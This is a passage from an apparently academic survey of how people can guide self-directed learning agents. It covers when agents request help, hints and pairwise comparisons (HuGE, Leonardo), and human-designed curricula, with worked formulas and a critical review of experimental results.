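To test whether it helps to ask at the right time, Akakzia trained three agents that asked at random, with fixed probabilities of 5%, 6% and 7%. Between 6.5% and 9.5% of their episodes were social. Their success rates were 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the agent with β = 50. These differences are well within the margins of error.

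Some weak evidence suggests that timing helped. The agent with β = 50 received 25 beyond goals for every 100 frontier goals, while the others received 19 to 23. It also built five-block stacks 106 times during training. The two random agents with the most similar shares of social episodes built them 71 and 87 times, although the partner proposed these stacks to them more often. Akakzia concludes that it is better to ask based on progress. But the count of 106 has a margin of 33, and the third random agent, which had the most social episodes, built 138.

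Which goals the partner proposes therefore seems to matter much more than when it proposes them, so people could make proposals when it suits them and lose little.

A person would struggle to answer this agent's requests as they came, because it completed more than three episodes per second. With β = 50, it would ask in 61% of episodes, or about twice per second, if its mean progress fell to 0.01. Even at the overall rate of 7% of episodes, answering every request would take about 47 hours at ten seconds each. Akakzia considers even 1,200 social episodes a significant number.

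### Comparing progress with and without help

An agent that asks whenever it is stuck will keep asking a partner who never helps. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012) avoid this in *Interactive Learning Gives the Tempo to an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner* by having the robot compare how much it learns with and without a teacher. Their learner, SGIM-IM, learns from demonstrations much as SGIM-D does, but decides when to request them.

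After each episode, the robot records how much its performance on that episode's goal has improved. It averages the recent improvements from practising alone (w_A) and from demonstrations (w_S), and divides the second average by a cost that discourages it from asking too often. The probability of requesting a demonstration is then

p = w_S / (w_S + w_A),

with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.9. Suppose the cost is 2 and the robot has been improving by 0.3 with each demonstration and by 0.1 alone. Then w_S is 0.15 and the robot asks 60% of the time. If the demonstrations stop helping, this falls to 10%.

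The first test was a simulated game of air hockey, in which the robot had to make the puck hit chosen points on the far side of the table. An obstacle blocked the way to some of them. The teacher, a program, demonstrated shots to only a quarter of that side. After 8,000 movements, the robot had about a tenth the average error of a robot without a teacher and did nearly as well as one using SGIM-D with a demonstration every 10 movements, the best fixed schedule that Nguyen and Oudeyer had found.

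The experiments also used the simulated fishing robot, with casts recorded from a person. SGIM-IM requested an average of 52 demonstrations in 5,000 movements and did better than SGIM-D with 61 evenly spaced ones. It did worse than SGIM-D with a demonstration every 30 movements, which is about three times as many as SGIM-IM requested. The paper reports p < 0.5 for the comparison with 61 demonstrations, which would be no evidence of a difference but may be a misprint for p < 0.05.

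Most of the requests came early, when a demonstration could show the robot how to cast beyond the small area where random casts usually land. The 10% minimum probably accounts for many of the others. If self-directed episodes last 15 movements and social ones 5, as in the researchers' diagram, the minimum alone would result in about 36 requests.

Timing may matter more for the fishing robot than for the block-stacking arm. The arm's partner always proposes goals that suit what the arm has already done, so the proposals are useful at almost any time. The fishing robot receives the person's casts in random order, so it can adapt the teaching to its needs only by choosing when to ask.

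### Choosing whom to ask, and for what

The same comparison can help a robot choose between teachers. In Nguyen and Oudeyer's *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?*, one teaching program demonstrated air hockey shots to three quarters of the far side, and another demonstrated shots to the remaining quarter, behind an obstacle. The robot asked the first teacher more often. Its requests to the second rose slightly after about 6,500 of 10,000 movements, when its overall error had stopped falling. Nguyen and Oudeyer think it turned to the difficult shots once it had learned the easy ones, but say they would need more runs to confirm this.

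#### SGIM-ACTS

The SGIM-ACTS robot also chooses what kind of help to request, either a movement to copy or an outcome to reach in its own way. Nguyen and Oudeyer tested it on a simulated arm with one joint, which had to throw a ball to a given distance and height or place it at a given angle. Placing is harder because the arm must be almost still when it releases the ball.

The robot had three programs as teachers, one expert at throwing and two at placing. It reversed the sign of two of the 14 numbers describing each movement by the second placing teacher. Copying this teacher therefore didn't work, but the outcomes it demonstrated were still useful goals.

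With two kinds of request for each teacher, plus practising alone, the robot had seven strategies. It divided the possible goals into regions and calculated a separate score for each strategy in each region:

interest = mean recent progress / cost.

The robot scored each strategy by dividing the progress it produced by 1 for practising alone and by 2 for asking a teacher, so asking a teacher had to produce twice as much progress to get the same score. It chose a region and a strategy together, favouring pairs with high interest. In 5% of episodes it chose at random, which let it keep testing strategies that had not worked so far.

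The robot had no information about what each teacher was good at, but its choices came to reflect their strengths. For placing, it rarely asked the throwing expert. It also rarely copied the movements of the placing expert it misread, but it tried to reproduce that teacher's outcomes about as often as the other placing expert's. For throwing, which it learned quickly by itself, it relied slightly more on its own practice.

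After 8,000 movements, SGIM-ACTS made smaller errors than robots that moved at random, practised only alone, or used only one kind of help from one teacher. It practised alone more as it learned.

#### A physical robot

Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut (2016), in *Strategic and interactive learning of a hierarchical set of tasks*, adapted SGIM-ACTS for Poppy, a physical humanoid robot. The robot held a stylus and had to touch given points on a tablet and draw lines with given endpoints and lengths. The teacher's demonstrations were movements the researchers had recorded by guiding another Poppy robot's arm by hand, and they only showed how to touch points.

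The demonstrations were very useful at first, because a robot that moved at random touched the tablet only 14 times in 3,000 attempts. After more than 700 attempts at imitation, Poppy had reproduced most of the demonstrations and switched to practising mainly alone. It then reached points well beyond those in the demonstrations and learned to draw longer lines than a robot that only imitated. After about 1,000 attempts, it also had a lower average error than that robot. Duminy and colleagues say more experiments should confirm the results.

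#### Teachers who are less helpful

Nguyen reports that choosing strategies by progress also protects a robot from a poor teacher. When a teacher kept repeating the same few demonstrations, a robot that chose this way did as well as with a more varied teacher, while one that chose at random did worse. A later robot could also ask how to divide a task into steps, and it learned which tasks needed that kind of help.

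The cost of asking could also reflect how available or willing a teacher is, although it was constant in the SGIM-ACTS experiments. Nguyen acknowledges that the tasks in this line of work "remain quite simple" and that the robots depend on recorded movements and outcomes rather than more natural communication.

### What people give up when the agent decides

An agent that decides when to ask for a goal also decides when people can steer it. Suppose a kitchen robot is steadily improving at putting cups into bowls, which nobody needs, while its owner wants it to make ice. If its mean progress is 0.1 and β = 50, it asks in only 0.7% of episodes. Its inability to make ice doesn't affect how often it asks, because the average includes only goals it already knows. It will ask more often when it runs out of things to improve at, which could take a very long time in a kitchen.

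None of these experiments tested this situation, but Akakzia's fingertip task came close, because the hand that practised only its own goals did worst on the test. If it was improving at those goals, a rule based on progress would rarely have made it ask for others. Agents based on language models may have the same problem, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) finds that these models choose different goals from people.

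Comparing progress with and without help solves only part of the problem, because it counts progress on every goal equally. If the kitchen robot improves by 0.02 with each lesson on ice and by 0.1 with each episode it spends on cups, SGIM-IM's formula gives a probability of asking of 0.09 at a cost of 2, so the robot would ask only at the minimum rate of 10%. The minimum therefore also guarantees people some influence when the robot learns faster without them.

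Who chooses the goal also matters. When the block-stacking arm asks for help, its partner can propose any frontier goal on its map. SGIM-ACTS chooses a goal before it asks for a movement to copy, and the teacher responds with the closest demonstration available. Akakzia suggests letting the arm request help with a particular kind of goal, or ignore proposals it considers irrelevant to its learning. This might make learning more efficient, but it would give the partner less control over what the arm learns.

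One remedy is to reserve a small share of episodes, r, for goals that people propose without being asked. The total external share is then

q = r + (1 − r) × P(ask).

With r = 0.005, a person could propose about 1,200 goals in 240,000 episodes even if the agent never asked for any. This would probably do little harm to learning, since the agents that asked at random did about as well as the one that used its progress to decide when to ask.

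Another remedy is to average progress over only the goals that people care about. The kitchen robot would then ask for help when it stopped improving at making ice, even if it was doing well with the cups. But its owner would first have to tell it that they wanted ice.

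## Hints and comparisons that bias what the agent explores

Someone who wants a kitchen robot to make ice can guide it without setting ice as its goal. They could suggest that it try the freezer, or say which of two situations it has produced is closer to ice. Hints like these make some choices more likely, but the agent can still do something else. Real people gave the hints in several of the experiments below.

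People seem to give hints without being asked. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) had 18 people train a simulated character called Sophie to bake a cake, using only positive and negative rewards. The rewards were meant as feedback on what Sophie had just done, but 15 of the 18 players also rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which Thomaz interprets as a hint to use it next. When Thomaz let players point out an object by clicking on it, Sophie learned better, both with an expert teacher and with untrained ones. When Sophie looked at objects before choosing what to do, people also timed their hints better, giving more when it had many options and fewer when it had few.

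### Suggesting actions to a robot

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007), in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, built a similar kind of guidance into Leonardo, an expressive robot that learns by playing with toy boxes. At any moment it can do one of three things:

- create a task, by turning the latest change it has seen (such as a lid opening) into a goal;
- practise a task it already knows;
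- explore, by trying an action on an object.

Two numbers between 0 and 1, called drives, influence whether the robot creates a task, practises or explores. Novelty rises after something changes, for 30 seconds divided by the number of times that change has happened, so it rises for 30 seconds the first time a lid opens and for 3 seconds the tenth time. Mastery is the average success rate on the tasks the robot could start from the current situation. High novelty favours creating a task, and low mastery favours practice. Low novelty or high mastery favours exploring.

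A person can influence the same choice by speaking. If they suggest pressing a button, the robot becomes more likely to explore, and if it does, it tries the suggested action first. If they say "Look Leo, it's open", the robot becomes more likely to turn the latest change into a task with that name. In either case, it may still do something else, such as practising a task it knows. After following a suggestion, the robot looks at the person, which gives them a natural moment to respond.

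Thomaz and Breazeal compared a session in which the robot learned alone with one in which a person helped. Pressing the toy box switched its colour between green and red. Sliding a control to the right opened the lid only when the box was green, and sliding it to the left closed the lid only when the box was red. The person knew how the box worked and had a list of phrases the robot understood.

Working alone for its first 50 or so actions, the robot created tasks for all four outcomes (open, closed, green and red), but they were tied to particular circumstances, such as the location of the box. With the person's help, it created six tasks. Five came from changes caused by actions the person had suggested, and the person had labelled four of the six. The robot also made its tasks more general three times. For example, it learned that it could make the box red whether the lid was open or closed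 and, after the person moved the box, that the location didn't matter either.

The session with hints shows that a person can be the source of most of a robot's new goals without being able to force any of them. The differences between sessions could be due to chance, since these were single sessions. The robot also found all four outcomes alone, so the session doesn't show that hints led it to outcomes it would have missed.

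### Nine untrained teachers

A larger study gives better evidence. Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, report sessions in which nine people without expertise in robotics taught Leonardo about a more complicated box. They compared these with sessions in which it learned alone (12 of them, judging by the statistics). The researchers asked the teachers to make sure that the robot learned to turn a light blue, open the lid and play a song. These are the averages for the six differences that were statistically significant:

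| Measure | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching one of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks involving the blue light | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Tasks involving the open lid | 1.0 | 1.77 |
| Test situations, out of five, from which it could open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions needed to turn the light blue in the test | 2.66 | 1.69 |

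The teachers steered what the robot learned. About 41% of the tasks it learned with a teacher involved the blue light or the open lid, compared with 18% of those it learned alone, assuming no task involved both. But it learned about a quarter fewer tasks in total with a teacher. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) also found, in *Experiments in socially guided exploration*, that guidance produced a more focused set of tasks, while exploring alone produced a more diverse one.

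Thomaz and Cakmak tested 12 differences. If none were real, on average fewer than one would pass a test at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain all six that passed. The weakest of these, in the number of tasks involving the open lid, passes only a one-sided test.

Even with a teacher, the robot could open the lid from fewer than two of the five test situations on average. None of the teachers concentrated on the song, the hardest of the three goals, although the researchers had asked for it. People may therefore steer an agent towards what is easy to teach, and the fishing-robot experiments suggest that this is the less useful choice.

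Fourteen people chose which objects to put in front of a second robot, Junior, and where to put them. Junior learned to predict what would happen when it poked or grasped the objects. For comparison, it also worked systematically through 756 combinations of object, position and action. One box's lid opened only when the box was in one orientation and a few places. People tried many small variations around those placements and few elsewhere, so Junior learned to predict rare effects like this one better from their examples than from the systematic trials. But 29% of the people never noticed that poking could tip some objects over, so they gave no examples of it.

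### Saying which of two situations is closer

Suggesting an action requires someone who is watching and knows roughly what to do next. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), only needs people to judge which of two situations is closer to a target. The target comes from outside, so the agent isn't fully autotelic, but it chooses which situations to return to and explore from on the way.

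Training repeats this cycle:

1. The program receives a target, such as a simulated kitchen with the microwave and two cabinets open.
2. It picks a situation that the agent has already reached, called a breadcrumb. It favours ones that seem close to the target, judging by people's earlier answers.
3. The agent tries to return to the breadcrumb, then acts at random for a while.
4. The program relabels the attempt with situations that the agent reached, and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led to them.
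5. Now and then, it shows people pairs of situations and asks which is closer to the target. They can skip a pair, and training continues if nobody answers within 30 seconds.

The answers train a neural network d(s, g), which estimates how far situation s is from target g. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(s₁ judged closer than s₂) = exp(−d(s₁, g)) / [exp(−d(s₁, g)) + exp(−d(s₂, g))].

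The program then picks breadcrumb s with probability

p(s | g) = exp(−α d(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α d(s′, g)),

where the sum runs over the situations that the agent has reached. In both formulas, a smaller d means closer. This is the convention in Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, a follow-up by largely the same team. The first formula in the original paper has the opposite sign, so closer situations get *higher* values, although the text and the second formula treat them as distances. Used together as printed, the two formulas would send the agent to the situations farthest from the target, so this is presumably a misprint.

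The number α sets how strongly the comparisons influence the agent's choices. Torne and colleagues call it the temperature, though strictly it is an inverse temperature. Suppose people say that situation A is closer than B in 19 cases out of 20, and the network has learned this accurately. With α = 1, the agent picks A 19 times as often as B. With α = 2, it picks A 361 times as often, and with α = 0.1 only 1.3 times as often. With α = 0, the comparisons have no effect and the agent chooses uniformly. Disagreement between people also makes the choice less extreme. If they prefer A only 60% of the time, the agent picks it 1.5 times as often as B at α = 1.

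The right α also depends on how many situations there are. Suppose the agent chooses among one promising situation and 1,000 others, and people prefer the promising one to each of the others 19 times out of 20. The agent picks it less than 2% of the time at α = 1 and about 87% of the time at α = 3. With many situations, α therefore has to be higher for the hints to have much effect, but a higher α also makes the agent more sensitive to errors.

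### How well comparisons guide exploration

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, with a program answering the comparisons. This table shows how far the agent was from the target at the end of training in four of them, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units, and lower is better:

| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Kitchen | Block stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
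| HuGE | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.0 |
| Hindsight relabelling without guidance | 1.15 | 29.6 | 11.72 | 4.1 |
| Comparisons used to learn a reward | 0.48 | 18.5 | 3.43 | 6.5 |
| The exact reward behind the comparisons | 0.05 | 0.0 | 2.84 | 6.6 |

Guidance made a large difference in every task. HuGE also did much better than the method in the third row, which is the more common way to use people's comparisons. Torne and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned reward. That explanation fits the four rooms and the maze, where the exact reward worked well and the learned one did not. In block stacking, however, even the exact reward failed, so the learning algorithm or the reward itself must have been the problem.

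An agent that favours rarely visited situations can also find distant targets, but it explores much more on the way. In a nine-room building, such an agent went through all the rooms before it reached the target room, while the guided agent went there more directly. As with Leonardo, the guidance saved time by narrowing exploration.

#### A crowd of annotators

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected comparisons from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, mostly acquaintances of the research team, who gave 2,678 answers in total. The researchers recommended that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average, so the whole group spent roughly three hours. No one had to be available at a particular time.

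The agent learned better from the crowd's answers than from the program's or from 1,670 answers given by four people. Torne and colleagues conclude that a wider variety of annotators does no harm. That seems right, but the crowd also gave 60% more answers than the four people, so it is not clear whether variety helped.

In other tests, a program answered in place of people. Five comparisons per round worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few. Asking more often helped the agent learn in fewer steps but required more answers in total. Training a network to estimate distance needed about half as many answers as using the chosen situations directly, because the network can apply what it learned to situations that nobody has compared.

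#### Real robots

A real robot arm learned to pick up and place socks with about 130 comparisons from one person. The main text reports 20 hours of training and the appendix about 30. The arm also learned to draw the letter U in about six hours, with 150 comparisons. The comparisons for each task would take a person about ten minutes at the crowd's pace of about four seconds per answer.

But each robot also started from five imperfect demonstrations, which trained both the policy and the distance estimate. The program treats later moments in a demonstration as closer to the target than earlier ones, so a 12-step drawing yields 78 comparisons. Five drawings yield 390, more than twice as many as the person gave. Torne and colleagues don't report a real-robot run without the person's answers, so it is hard to tell how much those answers added.

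These robots also started each attempt from roughly the same position. Without such resets, HuGE often chooses breadcrumbs that the agent can't reach from where it is, and the agent gets trapped. Balsells and colleagues solved this in a successor called GEAR, which estimates how often each pair of current situation and breadcrumb occurs in the agent's experience and rules out rare pairs. If no breadcrumbs are left, the agent explores at random.

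GEAR was tested on two real robots with non-expert online annotators, some of them paid. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl with 200 comparisons from 22 people in one hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations.

### What wrong hints cost

An agent whose reward comes from people's judgments also learns their mistakes, so if they rate a dead end highly, it learns to go there and stay. In HuGE, the same mistake sends the agent to the dead end more often, but the policy learns only how to reach places, not which ones are good. It learns to reach the dead end, and the places on the way, from attempts that actually got there. These skills are still usable after people correct the mistake, so a bad hint mainly wastes exploration.

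Leonardo has similar protection, because it scores each task by whether the task's goal came true. A poor suggestion wastes an action, and a poor label adds an unnecessary task.

Torne and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to a program's answers in the four-room task. With large errors, the distance estimate had three low points, only one of which was the target. The agent explored around all three and learned to reach them, though this took longer. In another test, they stopped updating the distance estimate before the agent had found the last room. The agent still reached that room, but again learned more slowly.

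Several later methods give up some of this protection. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) replaces the person with a model that interprets images and compares situations against a written instruction. Each situation has a rating that comparisons update, like a chess player's, so one wrong answer changes little. But the agent's reward depends on its distance from the top-rated situation, so if that situation is the wrong goal, the agent learns to reach it until further comparisons correct the rating. The method still succeeded about 95% of the time on average, against 45% for the best alternative.

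*SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for situations that are common in the behaviour people prefer but that it has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks over time, but the same preferences also train the main reward, so lasting mistakes in them can still affect the policy. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person shows which behaviour they prefer by intervening while a robot is acting, which changes the policy more directly. This may teach the robot faster when the person is right, but HuGE seems safer when many strangers give the hints.

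#### When the protection is weak

Torne and colleagues write that the policy converges to the optimal solution even with wrong or missing feedback. This can only be true if exploration eventually reaches the target. In a four-room environment, it does so fairly soon, even without good hints. In a kitchen with 50,000 possible outcomes, a robot that follows bad hints might not make ice in any reasonable amount of time.

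The errors in these tests were also random, so they partly cancel out as answers accumulate. But people may all make the same mistake, such as choosing a spot that is close to the target in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. More answers would then only make the network more confident in that mistake. If people prefer that spot to the doorway 19 times out of 20, an agent with α = 2 returns to it 361 times for each visit to the doorway. A lower α reduces this bias but also weakens good hints. Another safeguard would be to choose uniformly in some episodes, much as samplers based on learning progress make some choices at random.

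The policy also depends partly on the hints, because they influence which attempts it learns from. Torne and colleagues end an attempt when the agent gets stuck, because many steps in one place would bias the policy towards staying there. The policy also copies whatever actions led to a situation, including any detours.

On a real robot, wasted exploration can cause harm as well as lose time. The drawing arm could make only a few random movements per attempt, because every wrong stroke stayed on the board and made the rest of the drawing less useful for learning. Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration in the real world can also be unsafe. A hint that sends a kitchen robot towards the stove can be dangerous even if the robot's policy learns accurately from what happens there.

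## People choosing the order and difficulty of tasks

A hint affects one choice at a time. Someone who knows how skills build on each other can plan further ahead by deciding which tasks come first and when to make them harder. The result is a curriculum, which gives an order to the goals in a repertoire.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum as a set of tasks joined by arrows, where an arrow from one task to another means that the learner trains on the first before the second. A task can have several arrows leading to it, as a university course can have several prerequisites, and every route ends at the same final task. The paper's example is Quick Chess, which starts children on a 5-by-5 board with only pawns, then adds the king, and builds up to full chess.

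### Why the order matters

If practising one goal had no effect on any other, only the amount of practice on each would matter. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, divide the value of a little practice on goal m into three parts:

value(m) = w(m) × gain(m) + Σ w(m′) × gain(m′) + later gains.

Here w(m) is the importance of goal m. The first part is the expected improvement on m itself, and the second is the immediate effect on every other goal m′, which can be negative. The third is the improvement from all later practice, which depends on what the agent has learned by then. A sampler based on learning progress usually estimates only the first part and treats all goals as equally important.

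Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot cares only about ice, so w is 1 for making ice and 0 for everything else. Practising making ice achieves nothing until the robot can fetch water, so it is useful to practise fetching water first, even though the owner places no value on it in itself. The robot might learn to make ice if it spent 1,000 episodes on water and then 1,000 on ice, but in the opposite order it would probably learn only to fetch water.

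Order matters much less when skills are unrelated. When the scripted program Bob taught the six unrelated objects one at a time, the agent followed that order but didn't learn the whole set any faster.

### How untrained people order a lesson

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot photographs one at a time, in any order they chose, and told it each label. They were asked to use as few photographs as they thought necessary, and used about eight on average. The robot followed movement with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

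A learner that already knows that only graspability matters needs just two examples, one on each side of the dividing line. None of the 31 people started at that line. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Fourteen worked inwards from both ends of the graspability scale, fourteen moved along it from one end, and three showed only graspable objects.

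Khan and colleagues show why it can be sensible to start with extreme examples. Objects also differ in colour, age and many other irrelevant ways, so the learner may pick the wrong explanation. A very clear pair leaves open more explanations that involve graspability, which makes a learner that chooses among them at random more likely to pick one of these. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 with the dividing line at 0.5, the best pair of examples is at a and 1 − a, where

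a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2,

and c measures how much room the examples leave for explanations based on irrelevant features. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is 0.5, so the teacher should start at the line. With nine, c averages 3 for the first pair, which gives a = 0.94. Each new pair rules out more wrong explanations, so the best a falls to about 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 for the next three pairs.

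This matches the people who worked inwards, but not the equally large group who moved along the scale. The experiment can't show which group taught better, because the robot never learned. The participants also taught a single distinction rather than a series of skills.

### Sequences for a virtual dog

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, tested people's task sequences on an agent that did learn, a virtual dog that followed written commands in a simulated house. The final task was "move the bag to the yellow room", in a house with five rooms and three objects. People could train the dog first on any of 94 other tasks, set in 16 houses of varying complexity, but none of those tasks used the final command.

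Peng and colleagues recruited 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the results of 80, excluding those who had finished very quickly or designed only one-task sequences. Each participant designed a sequence, watched the dog train on it and then revised it at least once. The researchers evaluated each person's first and last sequences, 160 in total, averaging 3.4 tasks in length.

People chose the tasks, but programs gave the dog its rewards and punishments. One program commented correctly on half of its actions. Another commented equally often but was wrong 20% of the time, and a third commented only on actions about which the dog was unsure. The researchers measured how many comments the dog needed:

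| Human sequences compared with | Comments needed for the final task | Comments needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on the final task | Fewer, with every trainer | Fewer only with the first trainer |
| Random sequences | Fewer | More |

People's sequences beat direct training on the final task, but they usually didn't reduce the total amount of teaching. Narvekar and colleagues call the first measure weak transfer, because it doesn't count the preliminary training, and the second strong transfer. Someone who has to train the dog themselves will care more about strong transfer.

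The comparison with random sequences is hard to interpret. There were 200 random sequences of each length from one to four tasks, for an average of 2.5 tasks. The longer the random sequence, the fewer comments the final task needed. People may have done better on that task, and worse in total, partly because they chose more tasks. Random sequences also beat direct training on the final task, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any simpler tasks first.

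However, people did choose relevant commands. In 72.5% of their sequences, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random sequences. With the first trainer, human sequences of this kind required fewer comments than other human sequences, both for the final task and in total. Participants also preferred very simple houses that isolated one of these ideas, and complex houses that resembled the final house.

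Peng and colleagues then changed the dog's learning algorithm to use this tendency. On the final task, the new algorithm gave a higher starting probability to interpretations involving whatever the person had taught most often. As a result, the dog needed fewer comments with all three trainers. A self-directed agent could make a similar inference. If a person's proposals often involve water, for example, the agent's sampler could favour other goals that involve water, even when the person isn't there.

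### Changing the difficulty during training

The dog's teachers had to finish each sequence before it began. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, let users change the difficulty as the agent trained. At ten evenly spaced points in each run, a user inspected its progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it unchanged. There were three environments:

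| Task | What the user adjusts | Training steps | Steps between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid without hitting obstacles | Number of obstacles, up to 5 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Get over a wall, with a movable block to help | Height of the wall, up to 8 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Crawl to a moving target | Radius of the target, up to 40 (presumably its distance) | 10 million | 1 million |

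The crawling task took three hours to train, so the user made a decision roughly every 18 minutes. This is far less demanding than giving an agent a goal every second.

#### Inertia in a scheduled curriculum

The wall task shows how practising something easy for too long can get in the way of learning a harder skill. Zeng and colleagues first tried an automatic curriculum that raised the wall on a fixed schedule. The agent spent the first 3 million steps at an easy level, where it quickly learned to jump straight over the wall. When the wall became too high to clear that way, the agent had to use the block but failed to adapt, and its performance on the final task fell. Zeng and colleagues call this the "inertial" problem.

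The rewards help explain why the agent learned to ignore the block. It gained 1 point for landing on the target and lost 0.0005 points for every step. When the wall was low, a 200-step detour to fetch the block would have reduced its score by 0.1 points and brought no benefit. By the time the agent needed the block, it had practised ignoring it for more than half of its training.

#### What the human adjustments changed

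Zeng and colleagues report two runs of the wall task with human adjustments, and both did much better than the scheduled curriculum. One also clearly outperformed an agent trained on the final task from the start. The other learned less well than that agent at first but eventually matched it.

The agents also learned different skills. The agent that trained on the final task from the start always used the block, although only walls higher than 6.5 require it. The agent trained with human adjustments took the shortest route. A test that only measured success on the highest wall wouldn't show this difference.

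In the grid, the agent with human adjustments could handle all five obstacles, while the one trained directly on the final task failed when there were more than three. In the crawling task, the agent with human adjustments moved faster and reached the target once or twice more per test.

This is weak evidence that people are better than automatic teachers at choosing difficulty. Zeng and colleagues say only that the sample was limited, not how many people took part, and the two wall runs gave quite different results. The scheduled curriculum was also easy to beat because it ignored how the agent was doing. A sampler based on learning progress would probably have moved on from the low walls once the agent stopped improving there. Zeng and colleagues accept that detailed rules could solve the problem, but argue that people adapt better when situations are too varied to write rules for.

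### Dividing the work between a person and a program

Recent systems often let a program set most of the curriculum and leave a smaller part to people. They differ in which part people control and whether the program can override their choices.

#### The program chooses the order and the person demonstrates

Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point or push a cube around obstacles. Training works as follows:

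1. A person demonstrates the whole task once.
2. The program starts the robot near the end of that demonstration, so that it only has to finish the task. As the robot improves, the program moves the starting point back.
3. When several starting points are available, the program prefers ones from which the robot sometimes succeeds. Its second choice is those from which it always fails, and it picks mastered ones last.
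4. At intervals, the program asks the person for another demonstration. Each request starts from a position that is a little harder than the last.

On all four tasks, the robot ended with a higher success rate than it did with three other methods, and it needed less practice. Hou and colleagues also tested the effect on teachers, in a study with 26 people. The gradual order took less of their time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method in which the robot requests demonstrations. People also chose better demonstrations afterwards, without the robot's guidance, including in a task they hadn't seen before. This may be because each request resembled the previous one, so people didn't have to keep adjusting to unrelated situations.

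#### The designer gives the order and the program chooses the route

Liu and Chen (2026) reverse these roles in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. The designer specifies which environments lead to which, such as a maze leading to the same maze with one more obstacle, and a program called PATH decides which routes the agent follows.

At first, PATH takes random routes. It moves to the next environment when the agent's average score is high enough, and abandons a route if the agent fails to reach that score after a set number of tries. Later, it gives the agent more practice in environments where the agent recently did better than it had predicted, which suggests that there is more to learn. It also explores several routes from each environment the agent masters. Liu and Chen found that agents trained this way coped better with varied environments than those trained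 with earlier automatic methods.

The program can't reverse the order the designer set between two tasks, but it can abandon a sequence of tasks that isn't working. A badly chosen step therefore wastes a limited amount of practice. It could still block access to all the tasks after it, unless the program can reach them through another sequence.

#### A person can replace the reviewer

In *ARM-FM* (2025), one AI model writes a plan that divides a task into subgoals with rewards, and a second model reviews it. In any round, a person can take the reviewer's place if the system needs help.

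For a task in a corridor with locked doors, the model's first plan had too few intermediate rewards. A person advised the model to reward progress, such as crossing a door or entering a new room, and the model then wrote a more effective plan. In another set of 1,000 tasks, a language model checked the plans, and nobody had to intervene. This arrangement takes little human time, but the person has to notice when a plan is poor.

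In *AURA* (2025), a person's only role is to describe the desired skill in words. Language-model agents look up records of earlier training runs and write the stages of the curriculum, and a program checks that the stages are valid before training begins.

#### The program can reject human tasks

In the language-model experiments by Yu and colleagues, a difficulty filter keeps questions that the answering copy of the model gets right between 30% and 70% of the time. The filter applies to people's questions as well as the model's own, and people can't override it when it rejects theirs.

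Both the filter and the human examples seem to help. Without the filter, the larger model's average score fell from 71.0 to 69.1 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 38.1 in general reasoning. Without human examples, the variety of the model's questions, measured by how many different word pairs they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. Variety later rose again, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. With human examples, both variety and length stayed stable.

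Yu and colleagues come closest to comparing shared control with either side alone. For the larger model, mixing in 5% of the human questions worked better than using none or all of them, but for the smaller model the full human collection was clearly better. Shared control may therefore save a lot of human work without always giving the best result.

### Agents without a final task

Most of the agents in these experiments train towards a task that someone else has set, so researchers can easily judge a curriculum by how soon the agent masters that task. An agent that sets its own goals has no such final task. If 5% of its episodes are social, a person's sequence orders only those episodes, and in the other 95% the agent may practise later steps early or return to earlier ones. The improvements measured with the dog and the walls might be much smaller for such an agent.

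The findings about people are more likely to carry over, since people could begin with simple, relevant tasks whether or not the agent also has its own goals. But the block-stacking experiments suggest that planning helps only up to a point, because a partner's proposals worked about as well at random times as when the agent's progress had stalled, as long as the proposed goals were just beyond what the agent could already do.

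The experiments by Pappalardo and colleagues are closer to self-directed learning. A program chose what an agent practised from 256 written goals in a simulated survival game called Craftax. Before training, a language model estimated how much learning each goal would help with each of the others, as a number between 0 and 1. The program multiplied these numbers along chains of goals, with a penalty for longer chains, to estimate how useful each goal was as preparation. It then scored goals by

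learning progress × (importance + α × usefulness as preparation),

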